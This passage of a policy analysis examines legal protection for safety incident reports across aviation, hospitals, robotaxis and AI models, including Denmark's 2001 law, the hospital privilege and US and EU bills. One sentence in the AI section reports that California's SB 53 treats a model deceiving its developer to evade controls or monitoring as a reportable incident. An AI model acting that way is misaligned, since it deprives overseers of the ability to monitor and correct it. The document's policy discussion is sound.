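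The source of the figures also caused confusion. When NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy announced the 15,214 encounters in March 2025, FlightGlobal quoted her attributing the data to "a voluntary safety reporting system." The final report shows that the count came from radar. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that early estimates conflicted and that the NTSB formed a special group to reconcile them.

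Even a proper rate could mislead. Planes near Reagan National received 13.9 TCAS instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which made the airport look safer than average. But TCAS does not issue these instructions to a descending plane below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms. The data were therefore missing where the helicopter route crossed the approach, and the aircraft collided there at about 278 feet.

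### Warnings that nobody acted on

Before the midair collision at DCA, the FAA's failure to use its safety data was a bigger problem than a lack of data. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the NTSB's findings for Congress. An automated FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, because they focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. After a near collision in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport had proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, and it also rejected their request to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, on the grounds that "hotspots" were for ground traffic.

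Information also failed to reach people who could have used it. Helicopter operators seldom knew that their aircraft had set off an airliner's TCAS. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The Army did not take part in the national program that pools airlines' safety data and did not monitor flight data from its own helicopters. FAA data later showed that about half of the helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

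Confidentiality contributed to some of these gaps. The pooled program removes identifying details from airlines' data before sharing it, and members see only aggregates from other companies. Even the NTSB needs approval from the program's board to obtain data about a specific airline accident, and again to publish it. For this investigation, it received only high-level summaries of the ASAP reports. These restrictions may persuade airlines to contribute, but they make it harder for outsiders to notice a danger or check whether anyone is dealing with it.

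Legal protection did not remove every fear about reporting, either, though none of the evidence here points to fear of damages suits. Controllers said they felt comfortable using their voluntary program. But some other FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. She described events that staff had not reported even though the rules required it. Army pilots in the brigade that flew the helicopter had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision, and those the NTSB interviewed gave no reason. Homendy cites research in which pilots attributed not reporting to the effort involved, possible negative consequences and doubt that anything would change.

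The NTSB approved its findings two days before the first anniversary of the collision. According to *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (Funk, 2026), the Army finished its own report in May 2026 but released it only in October, with redactions, after months of pressure from the victims' families. Tim Lilley, a former Black Hawk pilot whose son was the jet's first officer, objected that the Army had assigned responsibility broadly instead of to individuals, and he wanted to know who had allowed the risks to persist. Investigations on the Annex 13 model avoid assigning blame so that people will talk to investigators, which leaves families who want that answer to seek it in court.

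## Whether legal protection brings in more reports

American pilots have had legal protection for nearly as long as they have been sending reports to NASA, so it is hard to tell how many they would send without it. Denmark allows a better before-and-after comparison, because its parliament changed the rules all at once in 2001. US hospitals are more like robotaxi companies, because a hospital may have to pay damages for the events its staff report.

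### Denmark's law of 2001

In 2000, Danish aviation organizations warned that air traffic controllers were not reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Controllers feared punishment, especially when they were partly at fault. Parliament passed a law to reassure them, and it took effect in August 2001.

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes how Danish law protects people who report incidents, drawing on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control. Nobody can prosecute or discipline a pilot, controller or mechanic over an event they report within 72 hours. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offense, and the public can't obtain the reports under the freedom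 of information law. An employer can still retrain a controller or take one off duty, but only for safety reasons.

*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to an international conference, describes the results. Over the first two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent compared with the old system. In 2002 the aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, and about 24 percent, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control. According to Denmark, nobody had reported events of this type before, but the paper gives no earlier count, so the size of the change is uncertain for air traffic controllers, the group the law was meant to reassure.

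Immunity was only one of several changes. The same law made reporting compulsory, with fines for staying silent, and the regulator gave each profession a list of the events it had to report. In terms of the earlier model of a company's choice, Denmark raised *F*, the penalty for an omission, and lowered *L*, the liability that an omission would avoid. Either change should produce more reports. Pilots and controllers also had to report each other's mistakes. After a close call, a controller could expect the pilot to report it, and could be sure of immunity only by reporting it too.

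The reports revealed many situations that could have put two aircraft on the same runway, and the authority and service providers took action. The paper, which is the regulator's account of its own program, shows that reporting improved. It doesn't show that flying became safer, because it contains no accident rate or independent count of close calls.

Sidney Dekker and Tom Laursen claim more broadly in PSQH, a patient-safety magazine, that every reporting system that became confidential saw a huge increase in reports. They add that reporting fell sharply or stopped when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had reported. Their evidence includes Nørbjerg's work on Denmark, so their claim doesn't independently confirm the Danish result. The Danish controllers feared prosecution and discipline, not suits for damages.

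### A privilege for hospitals

Congress tried to address fear of lawsuits in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can choose to work with a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects and analyzes reports from its members. If the hospital prepares an analysis for that organization and sends it, plaintiffs generally can't obtain the analysis in discovery. This privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or bills.

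If a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug, the patient's lawyers can still get the chart showing the dose, but not the hospital's analysis of why two similar vials were stored side by side. In the model, the privilege lowers *q*, the chance that a candid document reaches a plaintiff, but leaves the basic facts available.

Patient safety organizations began operating in 2008. By chance, a study by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) provides what amounts to a baseline from that year. Its reviewers identified harmful events in a national sample of patients discharged from hospital in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. They then asked the hospitals for any incident reports on those events.

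*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) found that all 189 surveyed hospitals had a reporting system, but the systems captured only about 14 percent of harmful events. According to hospital administrators, staff did not report 61 percent of events because they did not think there was anything to report, and the other 25 percent were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

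These figures put a rough limit on the effect of fear. Even if fear explained every event in the 25 percent, removing it would have raised the captured share from 14 to 39 percent. That would be a large gain, but most harm would still have gone unreported. Some of that fear would also be of a manager or an embarrassing meeting rather than a lawsuit. But the limit depends on the administrators' judgment, and a frightened nurse might well claim not to have realized an event was reportable.

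HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged from hospital in October 2018, ten years after the patient safety organizations started work. Hospitals answered questions about 266 harmful events and had missed 49 percent of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 percent, which leaves about 35 percent that they clearly had.

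TechTarget treats this as an improvement on 2012, and it probably is. But the later study also counted events that hospitals had found through other surveillance, which may not require anyone to file a report. The studies therefore can't show how much more staff were reporting, or how much of any increase came from the privilege. Most states already shielded some hospital peer review from discovery, so in those states the 2005 act added to partial protection.

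Again, the reasons for the missed events seem to have little to do with lawsuits. Staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm. A nurse who regards a bad drug reaction as an ordinary side effect has no reason to hide it from a plaintiff's lawyer, so legal privilege would not lead that nurse to report it.

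A smaller set of events tests hospitals' willingness to report. Hospitals had captured 94 of the events, and federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those to an outside authority. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. They also voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. Failure to identify events can't explain the ten omissions, because the hospitals had already captured those events, though an earlier inspector general's study, quoted in *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, had blamed low reporting to states mostly on that failure. The hospitals may have feared regulators or lawsuits, or misread the rules. Fifteen events are too few to give a reliable national rate, but the decision whether to report them is the closest hospital equivalent to a robotaxi company deciding whether to send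 NHTSA a crash report.

### Hospitals that don't trust the privilege

The weak results could mean that fear of lawsuits matters little, or that the privilege never removed that fear. Some evidence for the second explanation comes from HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), which drew on interviews with five patient safety organizations, four hospitals and several experts. Some hospitals did not trust the privilege to keep their reports out of lawsuits. The Supreme Court warned in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is little better than none, and state courts have interpreted this one differently. One legal expert thought some courts had read it more narrowly than Congress intended.

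Some hospitals avoid patient safety organizations because they expect more risk in court if the privilege fails. Others join but hold back reports. This is direct evidence that fear of lawsuits keeps institutions from sharing safety information, though it comes from a handful of interviews that HHS OIG did not fully verify. A broader survey that HHS OIG published in 2019 suggests that the problem affects a minority. It sampled 600 hospitals at random, and 79 percent responded. More than half of hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Almost all of those found it valuable, but about a quarter found the uncertainty over legal protection challenging.

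The law also created a database to combine reports from across the country. It received 200,110 reports in 2022, from only three patient safety organizations. One organization told the HHS inspector general that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Converting reports to the government's format costs money, and hospitals see little benefit in the analysis they get back. Some also fear that HHS would punish them for what they disclose, but that is a fear of regulators rather than lawsuits. In March 2026, the inspector general accepted that the agency in charge of the database had clarified how it protects the data. It is too early to know whether hospitals will submit more reports.

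Patient advocates, however, told HHS OIG they suspected hospitals of sending some reports to a patient safety organization only to keep them from patients and families. The office did not establish whether this happens. If it does, the privilege could increase the number of protected reports while reducing what injured people learn.

### Michigan admits fault and pays

The University of Michigan Health System took an approach nearly opposite to a privilege. Starting in July 2001, it investigated each claim, and when it found a medical error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. When it found no error, it explained why and defended itself vigorously. By February 2003, it had fully integrated this program with its patient safety work.

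*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares claims from before and after the change. The first two rows of the table leave out the transition between July 2001 and February 2003, while the others divide the claims at July 2001.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
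| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |
| Average cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Admitting errors did not bankrupt the hospital, but the study had no comparison group to show whether the program itself reduced claims. Claims were also falling across Michigan in the later years, and a 1994 state law had capped some damages and required notice before a suit. The hospital's actuaries had expected claims to hold steady, and the actual rate was more than 25 percent lower than their forecast. This suggests that the program helped, but a forecast is a poor substitute for a similar hospital that kept its old policy. Richard Boothman, the hospital's chief risk officer and the program's main architect, co-wrote the study.

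Incident reports from staff rose from 2,660 in fiscal 2001 to 15,650 in fiscal 2008, during the program, but they had grown at a faster rate before it, from 360 in fiscal 1998. The largest jump in the number of reports, from 4,705 to 9,420, came in fiscal 2005, well after the program was fully in place. According to Kachalia and colleagues, the program could in theory have discouraged reporting, because the hospital might tell patients what it found and pay them. The count includes any concern that staff raised, so it doesn't show how much of the actual harm they reported.

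Michigan protected its staff by usually settling in the hospital's name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national databank of malpractice payments. Boothman, Imhoff and Campbell, in *Nurturing a Culture of Patient Safety and Achieving Lower Malpractice Risk*, also recommend that hospitals study the causes of errors "in a legally protected way". Michigan's experience therefore shows that an institution can accept liability without silencing its employees, but it isn't a clean test of operating without legal privilege.

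### Apologies that juries can't hear

Most US states have a narrower protection, called an apology law, that keeps a doctor's expression of sympathy from being used as evidence in a malpractice suit. In some states the law also covers an admission of fault. Legislators hoped that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found some support for apology laws in *Does Sorry Work?* (2011). After states passed these laws, cases settled faster, and payments fell most where the injuries were severe. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), by Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi, reported less favorable results. It used eight years of claims data from a national insurer that covered 90 percent of the country's physicians in one specialty. After states passed apology laws, physicians who did not regularly perform surgery were more likely to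 be sued, and the average payment was higher. Surgeons saw no substantial change.

A likely explanation is that a patient can learn from an apology that somebody made a mistake. The patient's lawyer can't quote the apology to the jury but can look for other proof. A safe harbor that only limits the use of a crash report in court may have the same weakness. If an injured person can still learn from the report about a fault and prove it from the vehicle's logs, *L* may fall much less than assumed in the earlier example. Neither study measured whether doctors reported more errors, so they are evidence only about the legal consequences of admitting errors.

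### What else stops people from reporting

If fear of lawsuits were the main barrier to reporting in hospitals, a legal privilege that people trusted should have raised reporting sharply. This hasn't been tested, because many hospitals did not trust the privilege they were given. But the reasons staff gave for missed events suggest that even a perfect privilege would probably not have led them to report most of the harm.

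Other barriers are easier to find. Boothman and colleagues list reluctance to implicate oneself or a colleague, poor training in what to report, and a history of reports that led to nothing. A nurse who never hears back about a report may reasonably decide not to file another. The inspector general's figures support the complaint that reports lead to nothing. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of 40 reported events and changed a policy after only five. In the 2025 study, they investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and 11 led to improvements, according to the Advisory Board (2025).

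Workload also affects how much hospitals report. A hospital may have to describe the same fall differently to Medicare and to its patient safety organization, and one such organization told HHS OIG that this burden directly reduced the data it could collect.

Lawyers still contribute to the silence. Boothman and colleagues write that defense lawyers at hospitals that routinely fight claims tell staff not to discuss an injury with anyone, which also keeps staff from learning from it. In *Health Systems Turn to Communication and Resolution Programs to Identify Errors* (2017), the physician Alan Woodward recalls that doctors were told not to talk even to their spouses. Yet Boothman and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than 2 percent of negligent errors lead to a lawsuit. If those estimates are right, doctors may be reacting to advice and rumor more than to the actual risk, just as GM employees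 were when they took no notes.

### What carries over to autonomous vehicles

A robotaxi company differs from a hospital in that its vehicles record an event whether or not anyone wants to report it, and the company itself files the official report. The table shows how the barriers to reporting in hospitals apply to a robotaxi company.

| Barrier in hospitals | Equivalent at a robotaxi company | Would legal protection help? |
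|---|---|---|
| Staff don't recognize harm | Software misclassifies an event, or nobody reviews the log | No |
| Forms take too long | Staff have to sort through thousands of logged events | No |
| Staff fear blame | An engineer or remote operator fears losing a job | Yes, if it covers employees |
| Reports change nothing | Engineers see no fix after they raise a problem | No |
| The institution fears paying damages | The company fears the same | Possibly, if it trusts the protection |

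Sensors only partly solve the problem of recognizing incidents. A car that hits a cyclist will usually record the impact, but somebody has to decide which of many hard stops and close passes count as near misses. Software can also misjudge an impact, as Cruise's did in 2023. Even when legal concerns play no part, a company that defines a "conflict" narrowly can miss safety problems, just as a hospital can if it defines harm narrowly.

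Like NASA's promise to pilots, Denmark's immunity would do little to improve the company's own crash report. It would matter more inside the company, where a remote operator may be the only person who knows why a car hit a fence. Denmark also requires both sides to report, whereas NHTSA dropped most duplicate reports in 2025.

The hospital privilege is closer to what a robotaxi company might want, since a similar privilege would protect its engineers' analyses but leave the logs available to plaintiffs. The inspector general counted the harmful events that hospitals captured, but didn't assess how many candid analyses they wrote or how good those were. The hospital studies don't measure how privilege affects such analyses, which matter more to a company whose cars already capture the event.

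Michigan's approach may suit a robotaxi company better than it suits many hospitals. Michigan employed most of its doctors and owned its insurer, so it could accept responsibility without negotiating with dozens of independent physicians. A robotaxi company that controls its own claims could do the same. If it already intends to pay for its errors, a frank memo adds less to what it will owe. That lowers *D* in the model without any new law, though punitive damages would remain a risk.

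However, Michigan disclosed its errors to the patients it had injured, not to the public. A company could likewise explain the software's mistake to the San Francisco cyclist, pay promptly and fix the fault without adding anything to the public crash data.

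## Proposals to protect incident reports on automated vehicles and AI systems

The Michigan hospital changed its policy without a new law, but most proposals for robotaxis and AI models would need one. Its drafters would have to decide whether to protect the report a company files, its engineers' analysis of the cause, or the underlying facts, such as the car's speed. They would also have to decide who should be barred from seeing or using the protected material. Keeping a report from the public does not stop a plaintiff's lawyer from demanding it, and keeping it from a jury may leave NHTSA free to fine the company over it. The drafters would also choose between compulsory and voluntary reporting. They should also decide what a company would have to do to lose its protection, which most proposals leave out.

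So far, lawmakers have protected incident reports mostly from public disclosure. None of the laws and bills below appears to keep a company's report out of a damages suit.

### What carmakers share with one another

Carmakers already have a voluntary scheme modeled on one in aviation. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) began in 2018 with six manufacturers, according to NHTSA's 2020 paper of the same name. The manufacturers send data to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. MITRE (2025) assures them that it keeps the data secure, aggregates it and never lets anyone use it for competitive advantage.

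According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, nine carmakers that together hold about 80 percent of the US passenger vehicle market took part in the second study. Each could compare its own cars with the group's average. The nine did not include Waymo or Tesla, which files most Level 2 crash reports.

PARTS is better suited to measuring whether safety features work than to explaining why they fail. Business Wire reported that the partnership's effectiveness study considered whether a car had a feature when it left the factory, not whether the feature was on during the crash, although PARTS will try to determine that in later studies. This approach can show whether cars with automatic braking crash less often, but not why a driver-assistance system steered into a truck.

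MITRE gives its findings to the partners "for action within their own organizations", so outsiders may not learn whether anyone acted. Aviation's pooled program has the same weakness. The assurance to members mainly concerns competitors. Carmakers still have the original data in their files after sharing it with MITRE, and plaintiffs can still ask for it.

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program, AV STEP, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. Companies that joined would have accepted public reporting and independent assessments of their safety processes, and in return might have received exemptions from vehicle standards. According to Crowell, the carmakers' trade group replied that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefit for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the program to be mandatory.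 Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors, whom NHTSA had considered essential.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected few companies to take part. The companies' documented objection was to the burden, not to the risk of lawsuits. Still, if companies won't report more publicly for the prospect of an exemption, a voluntary program probably needs to offer them something more valuable or require less of them.

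### Bills in Congress

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the leading House bill on driverless cars, would replace the Standing General Order for ADS vehicles with a national repository. Companies would have to report the time, place, vehicles, injuries and a summary of the circumstances within 30 days of a crash or ten days of learning about it, whichever is later. The current deadline for a serious crash is five days. If the bill had been in force in 2023, Cruise could have waited until November 1, eight days after California suspended its permits, to send its first report on the dragging.

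The bill has no equivalent of the monthly report, so minor ADS crashes would drop out of the federal data. It also settles one ambiguity in the companies' favor by counting an injury only if the person was taken to a hospital from the scene. A motorist who drove to the emergency room the next morning would not trigger a report unless the crash met another condition.

Every quarter for five years, companies would have to report how many miles their vehicles had driven with the ADS engaged. Researchers now lack this mileage data, which would let them relate crash counts to distance driven.

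The bill would make the data public, subject to Part 512, the confidentiality procedure that Tesla used for its narratives. State agencies could also see the reports but would have to follow the same rules, and the bill exempts what they receive from disclosure under the federal Freedom of Information Act. Read broadly, that exemption covers everything a state receives, including passages that no company marked as confidential. States could not require their own crash reports unless the requirement was identical to the federal one, so California's new demand for full copies would probably be preempted.

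This would help a company little in court, because the SELF DRIVE Act preserves common-law liability. The San Francisco cyclist's lawyers could still demand the logs, the report and the chat threads in discovery. Like Tesla's redactions, the bill would affect people who have not yet thought of suing more than those who already have a case in court.

Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told Congress that an earlier draft of the bill allowed manufacturers to "hide the details of crashes occurring on public roads" (Brooks 2026). He also criticized the bill's main safety requirement, a "safety case" in which the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would keep this document and give it to NHTSA only on request. Brooks compared it to a quiz that companies "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have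 to turn in".

This criticism misses one advantage of a compulsory safety case. A company must write it, including the hazard analysis, even if the document might later help a plaintiff, whereas the company in the earlier model could choose to write nothing. Lawyers will no doubt still influence the wording.

A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Safety Data Act* (2025), would do almost the opposite. It would turn the Standing General Order's reporting requirements into regulations and prevent NHTSA from weakening them for ten years. Companies would also have to report monthly mileage by model, major software version, county and road type. They would have to describe every unplanned stop in which a vehicle got in the way of a bus, ambulance or construction crew, or blocked a lane until someone rescued it. NHTSA would publish everything in machine-readable form.

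The bill makes no exception for confidential business information. If courts read it literally, Tesla would have to disclose the software versions and narratives that a judge let NHTSA withhold in March 2026. Unlike the SELF DRIVE Act, the bill covers Level 2 cars. It would also require records of events in which nobody was hurt and nobody could sue, but only if the car stopped or got in someone's way. There would still be no record of a robotaxi running a red light and narrowly missing a pedestrian.

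A third bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would make the order's crash reporting permanent for automated commercial vehicles, most of which weigh more than 10,000 pounds. It would also commission a study of whether NHTSA's current reporting rules are adequate (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* points out that the manufacturer of a driverless truck would take on a human driver's duties. The manufacturer would therefore in effect be the driver in a lawsuit.

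None of these bills is close to becoming law. A subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by a 12–11 vote in February 2026 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). In June, Peters and colleagues saw no bipartisan agreement in the full committee. The AV Safety Data Act does not appear to have moved since the House referred it to the same committee in July 2025.

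The trucking bill got further, passing its committee 62 to 2, but the full House never took it up. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress in January, when all three bills will lapse. The Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee wants to start from the trucking bill again. Obando (2026), in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, reports that for now Congress faces a December 11 deadline to extend existing transportation programs.

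NHTSA has begun work on rules for how automated vehicles should behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans to seek public comment first. Morrison did not announce any change to incident reports, but a good test could make regulators less dependent on them by revealing some weaknesses before anyone got hurt.

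### AI models

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report incidents to a state office. Under California's SB 53 (2025), which took effect in January 2026, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

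Most of the incidents that the law lists involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such deception is a kind of near miss, which NHTSA's crash order would not cover.

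The public can't obtain these reports under California's public records law. The office may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, and it will publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. A person harmed by a model could still seek the developer's copy in discovery.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish an annual report.

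Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days, or within ten if somebody died. They must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. That last rule would be useful for robotaxis, whose software changes constantly, but the act largely leaves road vehicles to separate EU law.

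Authorities that receive these reports must protect trade secrets, and the act does not require them to publish the reports. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 73 has little to apply to until those duties start.

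Some researchers want a system closer to aviation's. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, since a user or an engineer may notice something that a company has no duty, or no wish, to report. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, 2024) calls on AI companies to promise not to sue outside researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith. This would protect the person who finds a fault from the company that made it, much as NASA's promise protects a pilot from the FAA.

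Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the law requires by letting evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each working within an agreed scope. The organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

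These evaluators may see internal evidence that would otherwise come out only in a lawsuit, and may see it before anyone is hurt. But they depend on agreements with the companies they assess. A company could use a right to redact trade secrets to remove a sentence that would help a plaintiff, and readers might not be able to tell. Its lawyers may also keep privileged analyses from evaluators, as they do from regulators, to avoid losing the privilege.

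The table compares the main schemes that are running, awaiting their start date or still before Congress.

| Scheme | What is confidential | Who can't see it | Reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTS | Each carmaker's own data | Other carmakers and the public | Voluntary | Running |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Whatever NHTSA accepts as confidential, and perhaps everything sent to states | The public | Compulsory | Passed a subcommittee |
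| AV Safety Data Act | Nothing, on its face | Nobody | Compulsory | In committee |
| California's SB 53 | The whole report | The public | Compulsory | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Trade secrets and similar material | The public | Compulsory | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company may redact | The public | By agreement | Under way |

A company that leaves out an important fact may face a penalty under the compulsory schemes, but it does not appear to lose confidentiality protection under any of them.

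### The case for a shield

Supporters of stronger protection can point out that this kind of confidentiality doesn't address the litigation incentive, because plaintiffs' lawyers can still obtain the report. The lawyers may also be able to obtain, for example, an engineer's memo on why the software misjudged a cyclist's speed, and engineers at other companies might learn more from that memo than from the crash report.

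A shield against plaintiffs would let the company write the memo and share it. Some hospitals held back reports because they did not trust their legal privilege, so the fear that plaintiffs will obtain such documents is real in at least some institutions. A shield might also help regulators, because the company could give NHTSA the memo without exposing it to plaintiffs.

Preventing the regulator from using companies' reports against them is harder to defend. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer, after reviewing footage and crash reports the company had submitted under the Standing General Order, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog. Each crash involved the software's competence at basic tasks such as changing lanes or responding to a partly blocked lane. If NHTSA could not have used Avride's reports against it, the agency might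 have had to wait for someone else to complain. NASA can promise pilots similar protection because the FAA can also learn of violations through radar and other means.

### Why injured people and safety engineers object

Lawyers for injured people rely on internal analyses to prove what a company knew, especially when they seek punitive damages. The vehicle's logs can show that the car failed to slow down, but not that a vice president ignored a warning about the problem. A privilege that covered the warning would keep the most serious evidence of fault out of court and remove much of the pressure on companies to act on such warnings.

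A company could also abuse the privilege by sending ordinary engineering work through the protected channel. Patient advocates suspect some hospitals of similar abuse. Lawsuits have exposed hazards that regulators missed, including the defect in GM's ignition switch, and a broad privilege could have hidden that defect for longer.

Consumer groups add that people may have no other remedy. Brooks told Congress that the draft SELF DRIVE Act did not prohibit companies from forcing customers into arbitration, where the rules of discovery don't apply. The bill as introduced doesn't prohibit it either. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, has campaigned against forced arbitration clauses for years. Protecting incident reports would harm the public record more if robotaxi passengers also had to take their claims to private arbitrators.

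Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants liability to create direct pressure for safer driving. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose holding a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver and making the manufacturer pay for its negligence. An injured person would not have to prove that the software was flawed, which can require expensive experts. The proposal would fail if legal protection for incident reports kept plaintiffs from learning how the vehicle drove.

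Protecting only the analysis would do much less damage. If the cyclist can win by showing that the robotaxi turned across an occupied bike lane, the logs matter far more than the memo. The trucking bill moves toward such a rule by giving the manufacturer a driver's duties. Combining this rule with a privilege for analysis seems more promising than the privilege alone, because injured people would lose some evidence but could win compensation more easily. The objection about punitive damages would remain unless the privilege excluded warnings that reached senior managers, and that exclusion would strengthen the existing incentive to keep bad news from them.

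### Publishing facts and punishing omissions

Another proposal responds to the critics by making protection conditional on honest reporting. A company would publish a fixed list of facts from the vehicle's logs and keep its analysis privileged. If it left out a fact it knew, it would lose the privilege for that crash.

In the earlier model, this adds to the expected penalty for an omission, *p* × *F*. Let *r* again be the chance that a plaintiff exposes the omission, and *A* the damages that the analysis would add once the company had to hand it over. Setting aside punitive damages for the omission itself, the company leaves out the fact only if the liability it saves, *L*, is greater than both costs together:

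*L* > *p* × *F* + *r* × *A*.

In the invented example, the omission saved $4 million against an expected penalty of $2 million. Suppose a plaintiff has a 25 percent chance of exposing the omission, in which case the company would lose the privilege and the analysis would add $10 million in damages. This risk adds $2.5 million to the expected cost of the omission, bringing it to $4.5 million. That is more than the omission saves, so the company reports the fact. If it reports fully, it can also write the analysis with little fear that plaintiffs will use it.

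The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, poses a related threat. It lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

One weakness of this approach is that a company that writes no analysis has no privilege to lose. Judges would also have to decide which omissions matter, and companies might distrust a protection that a court could withdraw years later, as some hospitals distrust theirs. That distrust would be reasonable if a company could lose the protection over an honest mistake. But if it could lose the protection only for deliberate omissions, the plaintiff would have to prove intent, probably without the documents that show it.

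### What each design would have changed at Cruise

If the law in October 2023 had made Cruise's crash reports confidential and barred plaintiffs and regulators from using them against the company, it would have protected more than NASA's aviation reporting system does. NASA's system excludes accidents, so an exact copy of it would not have covered those reports.

Legal protection for incident reports would probably not have gotten the dragging into the first report. The paralegal who drafted it didn't know about the dragging, and the lawyers who did know left it out for reasons that nobody has linked to a lawsuit. Staff were already writing frankly in the war room without such protection. With it, the "legal concerns" raised during the three-day delay over the DMV's video might have mattered less, if they were about damages at all.

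The shield would have had a clearer effect on what happened afterward. NHTSA and federal prosecutors could not have built their cases on the false report, unless the law made an exception for false statements. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging, and that pressure helped lead Cruise to publish the law firm's investigation. With full immunity for its reports, Cruise might never have done so.

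Suppose Cruise had been required to publish facts from the logs and could keep its analysis privileged only if those facts were complete. It would have had to state on a form whether the car moved after the first impact, how far and how fast it went, and whether anyone was underneath it. Someone who had checked the data would have had to sign the form. The paralegal could not have completed it without asking an engineer. By the time the paralegal circulated his draft, Matt Wood had known for almost eight hours that the car had probably moved with the woman trapped beneath it.

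NHTSA would therefore have had a better chance of receiving an accurate report on October 3, without relying on a video played over a bad connection. If Cruise had still left out the movement, the woman's lawyers could have demanded its privileged analyses. Cruise might have argued that the paralegal made an honest mistake, but two of the lawyers who received his draft had attended that morning's briefing, so the company as a whole knew about the movement.

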